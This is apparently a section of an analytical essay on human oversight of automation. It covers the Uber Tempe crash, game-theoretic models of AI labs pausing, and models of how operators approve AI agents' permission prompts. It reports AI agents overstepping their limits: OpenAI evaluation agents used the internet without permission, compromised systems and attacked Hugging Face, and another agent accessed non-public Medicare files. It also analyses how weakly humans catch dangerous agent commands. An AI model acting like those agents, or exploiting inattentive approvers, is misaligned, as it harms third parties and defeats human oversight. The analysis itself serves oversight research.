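On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

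| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | First detects Herzberg, as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings Herzberg into a normal field of view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds back braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
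| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash, but this driver had about one second. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction.

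Stopping would have taken her almost no effort, since turning the steering wheel was enough to take control. Watching a car that rarely needed help was harder. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring of reliable machines that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulator. But streaming a show for a whole trip also looks like a choice, and the NTSB describes her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. Penalties and inspections may be enough for an operator who decides not to watch, but one whose attention drifts needs an alarm or a colleague.

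### The company's part

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm. The delay lowered the rate of false stops and left the driver to respond to hazards the car did not brake for. However, the car sounded no alert until the second was over, too late for her to act on it. The design also ruled out emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision that full braking within the system's limits could not prevent.

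Uber switched off the emergency braking fitted by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, in autonomous mode because Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it test more cars. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the footage of the driver in the crash, and she had received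 a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped delaying its own system's emergency braking. Uber could take all of these precautions without needing a more conscientious driver.

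### How liability changes the incentives

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

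Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She instead pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

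For a strategic operator, the deterrent effect of liability is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose a bored driver who watches a show during a trip has a one in 50,000 chance of being prosecuted. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, so this order of magnitude is at least conceivable. Liability then deters the driver only if the punishment is more than 50,000 times as bad as missing the show on one trip. If supervisors reviewed one trip in a hundred and always caught the violation, a penalty just over 100 times as bad would be enough, and losing a job is probably worse than that.

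The inspection game also applies between the company and the operator who oversees the automated system. The company is the inspector, and the operator may break a rule. Uber already had the recordings, so its checks would have been fairly cheap. A driver can also learn from experience that supervisors check, but is very unlikely to notice a risk of one in 50,000 over 73 trips.

Liability also has to fall on whoever controls the precautions. Suppose a second driver costs 4 per trip and reduces the expected harm from crashes by 10. A company that bears the whole loss will hire one, but a company that bears only 30% of it will not, because it would spend 4 to save 3. Making the safety driver bear the remaining 70% gives her a stronger reason to watch the road, but she cannot hire a second driver or turn Volvo's emergency braking back on.

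Heavy liability can also make operators too cautious. Someone who faces prosecution for a miss but no penalty for a false stop has a reason to stop the system whenever in doubt. In a test car, this may waste only a little time. Where stops are expensive, the employer pays for the higher false-stop rate, f. Agarwal and colleagues' auditor stayed silent because of the opposite incentive.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

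In Tempe, one person had seconds to act. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, several teams had weeks. During an internal security evaluation, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI has published this chronology of what its staff noticed and did:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No halt reported |
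| 27 June | An alert led to the security evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had compromised an internal service | Took the service offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led to the same evaluation | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
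| 25 July | The investigation was under way | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

Responders began to stop the runs on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert and six days after the attack had ended. Perez notes that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but that ability was of little use until someone realised there was a reason to use it.

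Lack of information explains what happened on 27 June less well than what happened in the days before 19 July, because by 27 June responders had already connected suspicious activity to the evaluation. An interrupted evaluation can usually be run again, so stopping it unnecessarily would probably have done little harm. OpenAI does not explain why the staff advised against stopping it. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

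Unclear authority may have contributed. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviour requires escalation and who may decide to pause or end an activity. But the evidence about the early warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June or the response after 19 July.

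### Twelve weeks to report an intrusion

In another case, the operator learned of the harm long after the run. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Documents released by the Australian government on 23 November 2026 show where the delays occurred. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team was reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. Staff there first saw the message after almost 36 hours, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

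OpenAI could have stopped the agent while it was running, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone knew about the problem. Services Australia, which could have secured the website, didn't find out for twelve weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agency's inbox for such warnings attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day. Staff had to pick out real warnings from false alarms, which is the problem Tong's model predicts for a robot that asks too often.

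The delay between 12 August and 10 September is harder to attribute to ignorance. A company that promptly reports an intrusion invites criticism and possibly legal claims, while much of the benefit goes to the victim. Liability for the intrusion alone can therefore discourage disclosure, and a separate penalty for late notice would counteract this. It is not known whether OpenAI delayed for such reasons. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's reporting framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track for security reasons, but that track concerns publication and hardly explains why a private email was late. The prime minister said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's protocols had fallen short.

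### When each firm waits for the other

Stopping a single evaluation mainly affects the company that runs it. Pausing the development of a leading model can also let a rival get ahead. Suppose two firms would both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

| | Firm B stops | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
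| Firm A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does best to copy the other, so both stopping and both continuing are equilibria, as with asking and checking in the folder game. If firm A thinks B will stop with probability s, its expected payoff is 4s from stopping and 3s + 2(1 − s) from continuing, so it should stop only if s is above two thirds. Two firms that both want a pause may therefore never start one, because each doubts that the other will stop.

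OpenAI's behaviour does not fit this game well, because it twice paused training in response to its own agents' conduct and did not make either pause conditional on what a rival did. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused further training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

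The game leaves out what a firm loses by continuing after an incident. Further attacks could damage its own systems and expose it to lawsuits or government intervention. If that expected loss is d, continuing while the rival also continues is worth 2 − d, so stopping alone, which is worth 0, is better once d exceeds 2. The disadvantage of stopping alone may be far smaller for a two-week pause. If such a pause is worth 1.8, it is better than continuing whenever d exceeds 0.2. OpenAI also had less to lose when it shut down a model on 25 July, because the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

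So the unilateral pauses are consistent with self-interest and give little reason to expect a long pause. Some work also continued during them, and a table with only "stop" and "continue" cannot represent a partial pause.

Anthropic's policy for larger pauses is closer to the game. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company with a lead loses less by stopping alone. If the lead raises its payoff from stopping alone to 2.5, it should stop whatever the rival does. The rival then gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so it also stops.

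This result depends on the rival preferring a joint pause. If overtaking a stopped leader were worth 5 to the rival, it would continue, and the leader would have a reason to resume once its advantage had shrunk. In a close race, no firm has a significant lead, so the policy would not require any of them to pause. The abandoned pledge did not depend on a firm having a lead, but a less cautious rival might have overtaken a firm that kept such a pledge.

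Governments can also change the game between firms by ordering a stop, but an order to only one firm puts that firm in the worst position, where it stops while its rivals continue. In June 2026, while Anthropic's two models were unavailable under the US government's order, OpenAI delayed a release under protest at the government's request, as Perez reports.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. These endorsements can raise each firm's estimate of s, but in this game they are weak evidence of what a firm will do. A firm that plans to continue gets 3 if its rival stops and 2 if its rival continues, so it also has a reason to endorse a pause. Evaluators who can see whether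 training has stopped would give rivals better evidence than a promise.

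## How the models fit the observed behaviour

The most precise figures for testing the models come from approval prompts. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% late in one. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Yan's participants, who had no other work to do, stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

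### The logistic curve

The logistic model of a noisily rational operator predicts a catch rate above one half at every level of noise β, so it cannot produce the observed rate of 13.6%. Chance cannot explain the gap, because 1,053 people deciding by coin flip would almost certainly have refused between 45% and 55% of the commands. Differences between testers cannot explain it either, because an average of rates above one half is also above one half.

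The model also does not explain well why the catch rate falls during the session. If β is constant, the catch rate for a given kind of command is constant too. If β grows as people tire, every rate moves towards 50%, so a tired operator would also refuse nearly half of the good commands. An operator who refuses only 3% of good commands must have a β of at most about 0.29 times the value of a good command, and would then catch 97% of the commands that do as much harm as a good command does good.

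This rules out the curve only for operators who know what the command is worth and want to prevent the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant their noisy operator to err in "unimportant" situations, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The testers may have mainly wanted to finish the session. The curve gives a refusal rate of 13.6% if approving the command was worth 1.8β to them, and 5% if it was worth 2.9β. So the formula still works if the testers preferred to approve dangerous commands and this preference grew as the session went on. People with a paid task to complete might have such a preference, but they would then not be the operators the off-switch game describes.

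Yan's participants fit the curve better. A single β matches their two rates if the benefit of a necessary action was about seven times the harm of an overreaching one, which is plausible for a ride to the airport and $12 of unwanted travel insurance. However, 35% of the people who decided on every action approved the insurance, compared with 61% of those who received the same prompt under their own rules. The difference was in the same direction for all seven overreaching actions and averaged 26 percentage points after adjustment. Having written a rule beforehand should not affect an operator who responds only to the value of an action. Part of the difference may arise because "never" rules removed some prompts.

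One simple way to fix the model is to assume that some testers did not look at the command. If those who looked followed the logistic curve and the others approved everything, between 13.6% and 27% of testers looked, and between 5% and 10% did so late in a session. This assumption accounts for the numbers but does not explain why people stop looking.

Wängberg and colleagues' model can also match the observed error rates, because it has separate error rates for good and harmful actions. It can match any other pair of rates too, so the data cannot be evidence against it.

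### When attention has a price

Rational inattention, a theory from economics, assumes that people choose how much to learn about their options before deciding, and that learning takes effort. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, assume that this effort is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, which here measures the person's uncertainty. Roughly, each yes-or-no question the person asks adds to the effort. They choose which questions to ask, such as whether a command deletes anything, and stop when another answer would not be worth the effort.

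For a choice between approving an action of value U and refusing it for a value of 0, their main theorem gives

π(U) = a × exp(U/λ) / (a × exp(U/λ) + 1 − a).

Here λ is the utility the operator gives up per unit of information, and a is the operator's overall approval rate. When a is one half, the formula becomes the logistic curve with λ in place of β. The noisily rational operator is the special case with no more reason to approve than to refuse before looking. Few people at a coding prompt are in that position, because nearly all the earlier commands were harmless.

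The formula is easier to use in log-odds. The log-odds of approving a particular request equal U/λ plus the log-odds of a. An overall approval rate of 97% has log-odds of 3.48. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, a rate with log-odds of 1.85, so U/λ is 1.85 − 3.48 = −1.63.

| Catch rate | Log-odds of approval | Implied U/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early) | 1.59 | −1.89 |
| 13.6% (average) | 1.85 | −1.63 |
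| 5% (late) | 2.94 | −0.53 |

Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question has an information cost of about 0.69λ when both answers are equally likely. On average, the testers therefore behaved as if a dangerous command did harm worth little more than twice that. This is quite plausible for someone in a test environment, but would be hard to believe of someone whose own database was at risk.

The decline has two possible explanations, which give the same catch rates. The effort that attention requires could have risen to about 3.6 times its early level as people tired. Alternatively, that effort could have stayed the same while the overall approval rate rose from 97% to 99.2%, as it might if dozens of harmless prompts had convinced people that harm was rarer than they first thought.

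These calculations use the approval rate of real users, and the value of U/λ at the end of a session is sensitive to that rate. If the rate were 95%, the late value would be zero. If it were 93%, the figure Anthropic had published earlier, the late value would be +0.36, meaning that late testers approved dangerous commands more readily than ordinary ones. The average value would still be negative, at −0.74.

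In a complete application of the theory, the approval rate is also a result of the operator's choice. If one folder deletion in ten is harmful, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, Matějka and McKay's conditions give

a = 0.9 / (1 − exp(−50/λ)) − 0.1 / (exp(10/λ) − 1)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Combined with the formula for π(U), this determines both error rates:

| Price of information λ | Overall approval rate | Catch rate h | False-stop rate f |
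|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 83% | 72% | 11% |
| 30 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 40 | 91% | 26% | 7% |
| 50 | 97% | 7% | 2% |
| 55 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As attention takes more effort, the operator eventually approves everything without looking. At λ = 50, the approval rate is 97% and the catch rate is 7%. This is close to the observed behaviour, and no value of β can produce it. But the example assumes far more harm than ordinary coding probably involves, so the match does not confirm the theory.

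*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) allows penalties on information other than the entropy-based one. It shows that, for a single set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can then produce the same choice probabilities as any model in which people add a random error to the value of each option. One experiment with one mixture of prompts therefore cannot show whether people limited their attention or made errors. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) works out what data can identify in a flexible class of such models.

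How a model measures the effort of processing information also affects its predictions about help from a second AI system, such as one that reviews each command first. According to *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt showed that machine predictions never make decisions worse in a model with two states, two actions and an entropy-based measure of effort. Under more general measures, advice can make the final decisions worse even though the person is better off overall because they save effort.

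### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to recognise harm from their willingness to refuse. Each request gives the operator an impression of how dangerous it is. In the standard version, the impressions from good requests follow a bell curve, and those from harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *sensitivity*, written d′, as the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The operator refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*.

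The two error rates determine the sensitivity:

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z(h) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share h of the curve below it. If f is 3%, z(f) is −1.88. A catch rate of 13.6% has a z of −1.10, so d′ is 0.78. For a catch rate of 5%, z is −1.64 and d′ is 0.24. At a sensitivity of 0.78, a random harmful command looks more dangerous than a random good one 71% of the time. At 0.24 the share is 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

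Both rates for Yan's participants come from the same people, so neither has to be taken from another source. Those who decided on every action had a d′ of 1.8, and a harmful action looked worse to them than a necessary one about 90% of the time. They could therefore tell the two apart, although the actions were described in plain language.

Anthropic's testers are harder to assess because their false-stop rate is unknown. The 3% comes from real users doing other work, and it includes justified refusals. If one real prompt in ten were harmful and users caught 13.6% of those, f would be 1.8% instead of 3%, and d′ would rise to 1.0. If one in a hundred were harmful, the correction would be negligible. A difference between testers and real users would matter more. If the testers refused 10% of ordinary commands, their average sensitivity would be only 0.18, and their late sensitivity would be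 below zero. The post would be much more informative if it reported how often the testers refused ordinary prompts.

The false-stop rate, f, would also help to explain the decline in the catch rate. If f stayed at 3%, sensitivity fell from 0.93 early in the session to 0.24 late. But people could also have kept their early sensitivity and raised their criterion, in which case a catch rate of 5% would go with a false-stop rate of about 0.5%. People who stop reading lose sensitivity, while Wolfe and colleagues found that people who searched for rare targets mainly changed their criterion. Anthropic would need to compare how often people refused ordinary commands early and late in the session to distinguish these explanations.

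Even careful operators can have low sensitivity if the prompt does not show what matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether cues to a problem are accessible from whether the overseer can detect them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to user review. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. More effort would help users who see such a request only if they opened the script. They resemble the operators in Garber and colleagues' model, who would need to see the files to make a better decision.

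An interface's design can also move the criterion without visibly changing accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with the AI system miss this. It reports that people who receive hypotheses from an AI system have thresholds similar to those of people without AI assistance, and contrasts this with systems that give recommendations. An approval prompt is closer to a recommendation than to a hypothesis, since the agent has already chosen the action.

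### Whether asking still pays

In the folder example, asking the operator instead of acting alone changes the expected value by 5h − 9f, where h is the catch rate. With f = 3%, the change is 0.68 − 0.27 = 0.41 at h = 13.6% and 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 at h = 5%. Asking breaks even at h = 5.4%, so the prompts go from slightly useful to slightly harmful during the session.

The late result is too close to zero to support a firm conclusion. The 5% catch rate comes from only some of the testers. If there were 200 of them, chance alone would typically move it by about 1.5 percentage points. The overall refusal rate also includes justified refusals. If it stays at 3% and one prompt in ten is harmful, as the example assumes, then f is 2.8% when h is 5%, and asking exactly breaks even. If people raised their criterion instead of losing sensitivity, so that f fell to 0.5%, asking would still add 0.2. It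 would also add about 0.1 if refused agents recovered half of the lost benefit by another route.

In the other direction, a false-stop rate of 7.6% would be enough to make asking useless even at the average catch rate of 13.6%.

The frequency and size of the harm matter most. The table shows how large a loss must be, as a multiple of the gain from a good action, for asking to be better than acting alone.

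| Share of requests that are harmful | h = 13.6%, f = 3% | h = 5%, f = 3% | h = 5%, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 22 | 59 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 220 | 600 | 100 |

If a harmful command loses five times what a routine command gains, asking an operator with the average catch rate is worthwhile when one request in ten is harmful. When one in a hundred is harmful, asking the same operator loses about 0.23 per request. But the loss from a deleted production database could easily be thousands of times what a routine command gains. Asking would then be worthwhile even late in a session and even if only one request in a thousand were harmful. The testers' low catch rate is therefore a poor reason to remove prompts for the most destructive commands, unless something better replaces them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

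In this calculation, asking a rationally inattentive operator could never be harmful, because the operator can always approve everything and makes the effort to get information only if it improves their decisions enough. If the late rates really were 5% and 3% and the folder payoffs were right, these people would have done better without looking at all. That would be evidence of error, but only weak evidence, because the rates are so close to breaking even.

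### Habit, trust or a sensible economy

Someone who approves nearly everything may do so from habit, from misplaced trust in the agent, or because close reading is not worth the effort. Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are "clicking through reflexively". The testers' results make this plausible, although careful reading could also produce that approval rate.

In Yan's data, people who decided on all 18 actions spent 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per action, which gives a rough idea of how long careful reading takes. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 requests takes 2.2 hours. If one of them is harmful and the reader has a 60% chance of catching it, each catch takes about 3.7 hours. Reading everything would then be worthwhile only if the average harmful action did damage worth more than 3.7 hours of the reader's time, and the threshold would be higher once we count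 the 59 good actions this reader would refuse. If one request in a hundred were harmful, each catch would take 22 minutes. Shell commands may well take longer to read than Yan's plain descriptions.

Under signal detection theory, approving nearly every request can also be sensible. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how the best criterion depends on sensitivity, the frequency of the signal and the payoffs. In the folder example, an operator with a sensitivity of 0.78 should refuse more readily than the testers did. The best criterion gives h = 36% and f = 13%, and asking then adds 0.66 instead of 0.41. An operator with a sensitivity of 0.24 can barely recognise danger. The best criterion for them refuses fewer than one request in a hundred, and asking adds almost nothing, so better information would help them more here than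 greater caution.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who receive advice from an AI system. A tendency to accept the advice helps people when the system is more accurate than they are, but can hurt them when it is less accurate. When both are about equally accurate, neither a tendency to accept nor a tendency to reject helps. The model only counts right and wrong answers, so it is less suited to a prompt where one mistake can be far worse than another.

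We can also work backwards from the observed behaviour to the stakes that would make it optimal. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, the approval rate is 97% and the catch rate is 13.6%. Rational inattention then implies that people treat the loss from a harmful command as about 450 times the gain from a good one. Signal detection theory, with f at 3%, gives about 310. These ratios could be reasonable for someone running ordinary commands in a project with good backups, but they look far too low for someone whose agent can delete a production database.

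People's own accounts support all three explanations. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage, and 57.0% said they were more likely to grant it when they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

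### Why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. However much data an observer has, it shows only the person's behaviour, and the observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

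"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a tester who approves a dangerous command may have wanted to prevent harm but not read the command, may have read it and only wanted to finish, or may have wanted to prevent harm and systematically chosen the worst way to do so. All three explanations predict the same approval. Wängberg and colleagues deliberately used this freedom to replace an operator who errs with a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite.

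Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description does not rule out the stranger ones. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do their negatives, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They also conjecture, with an informal argument, that any explanation people would find reasonable is complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. All of the results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable language for the descriptions.

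An AI system that learns from its operators' approvals can reach opposite conclusions depending on how it models them. If it assumes a logistic operator and people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, it will conclude that the value of these commands to them, U, is +1.8β. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident. If it allows for inattention, it would conclude from the same approvals that U is negative, at −1.6λ.

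Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs beliefs about what people plausibly want and how they plausibly err, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree on when someone has made a mistake. For approval prompts, fairly modest assumptions may be enough: people would rather not lose their own work, they like being paid, and they understand simple instructions.

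### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Given such assumptions, experimenters can learn much more by changing the situation, starting with the stakes, than by collecting more approvals under the same conditions. If the overall approval rate stays at 97%, then under rational inattention, people who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would catch about 45% of commands twice as harmful and 80% of commands three times as harmful. Someone who clicks from habit without reading would catch no more than before. Yan's participants refused a public post about their trip more often than they refused the insurance, but those actions differed in more than their stakes. A better test would plant harmless imitations of mildly and severely dangerous commands in people's real projects.

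It would also be useful to vary how often harm occurs. Someone who saves effort because harm is rare should read more closely once they learn that it has become common, while someone acting purely out of habit should change more slowly. Experimenters would have to record false stops as well as catches. If both rates rise, people may only have lowered their criterion for stopping a request, whereas a rise in the catch rate alone means they have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

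Telling people which harmful requests they approved mainly tests whether they had trusted the agent too much. This feedback should make them more careful if they had, but it should make little difference if they already knew the risk and had decided that reading the requests was not worthwhile. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught more silent defects after feedback without checking more often, which suggests that they had been willing to look but had not known where.

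Paying operators for accuracy would show how much of the problem is lack of effort. A bonus for each harmful command caught, with a penalty for each false stop, should increase the sensitivity of people who had been skimming, and should do much less for people who already read every prompt but cannot tell what the command will do. In Rauhut's laboratory experiment, inspectors checked more often when catching a thief paid more, but each check revealed the truth, so the experiment could not test judgement. Researchers studying approval prompts could offer these incentives to half of the participants and show half of each group a preview of the command's effects. If the incentives help only those who see the preview, people need both a reason to read the prompts and more informative prompts.
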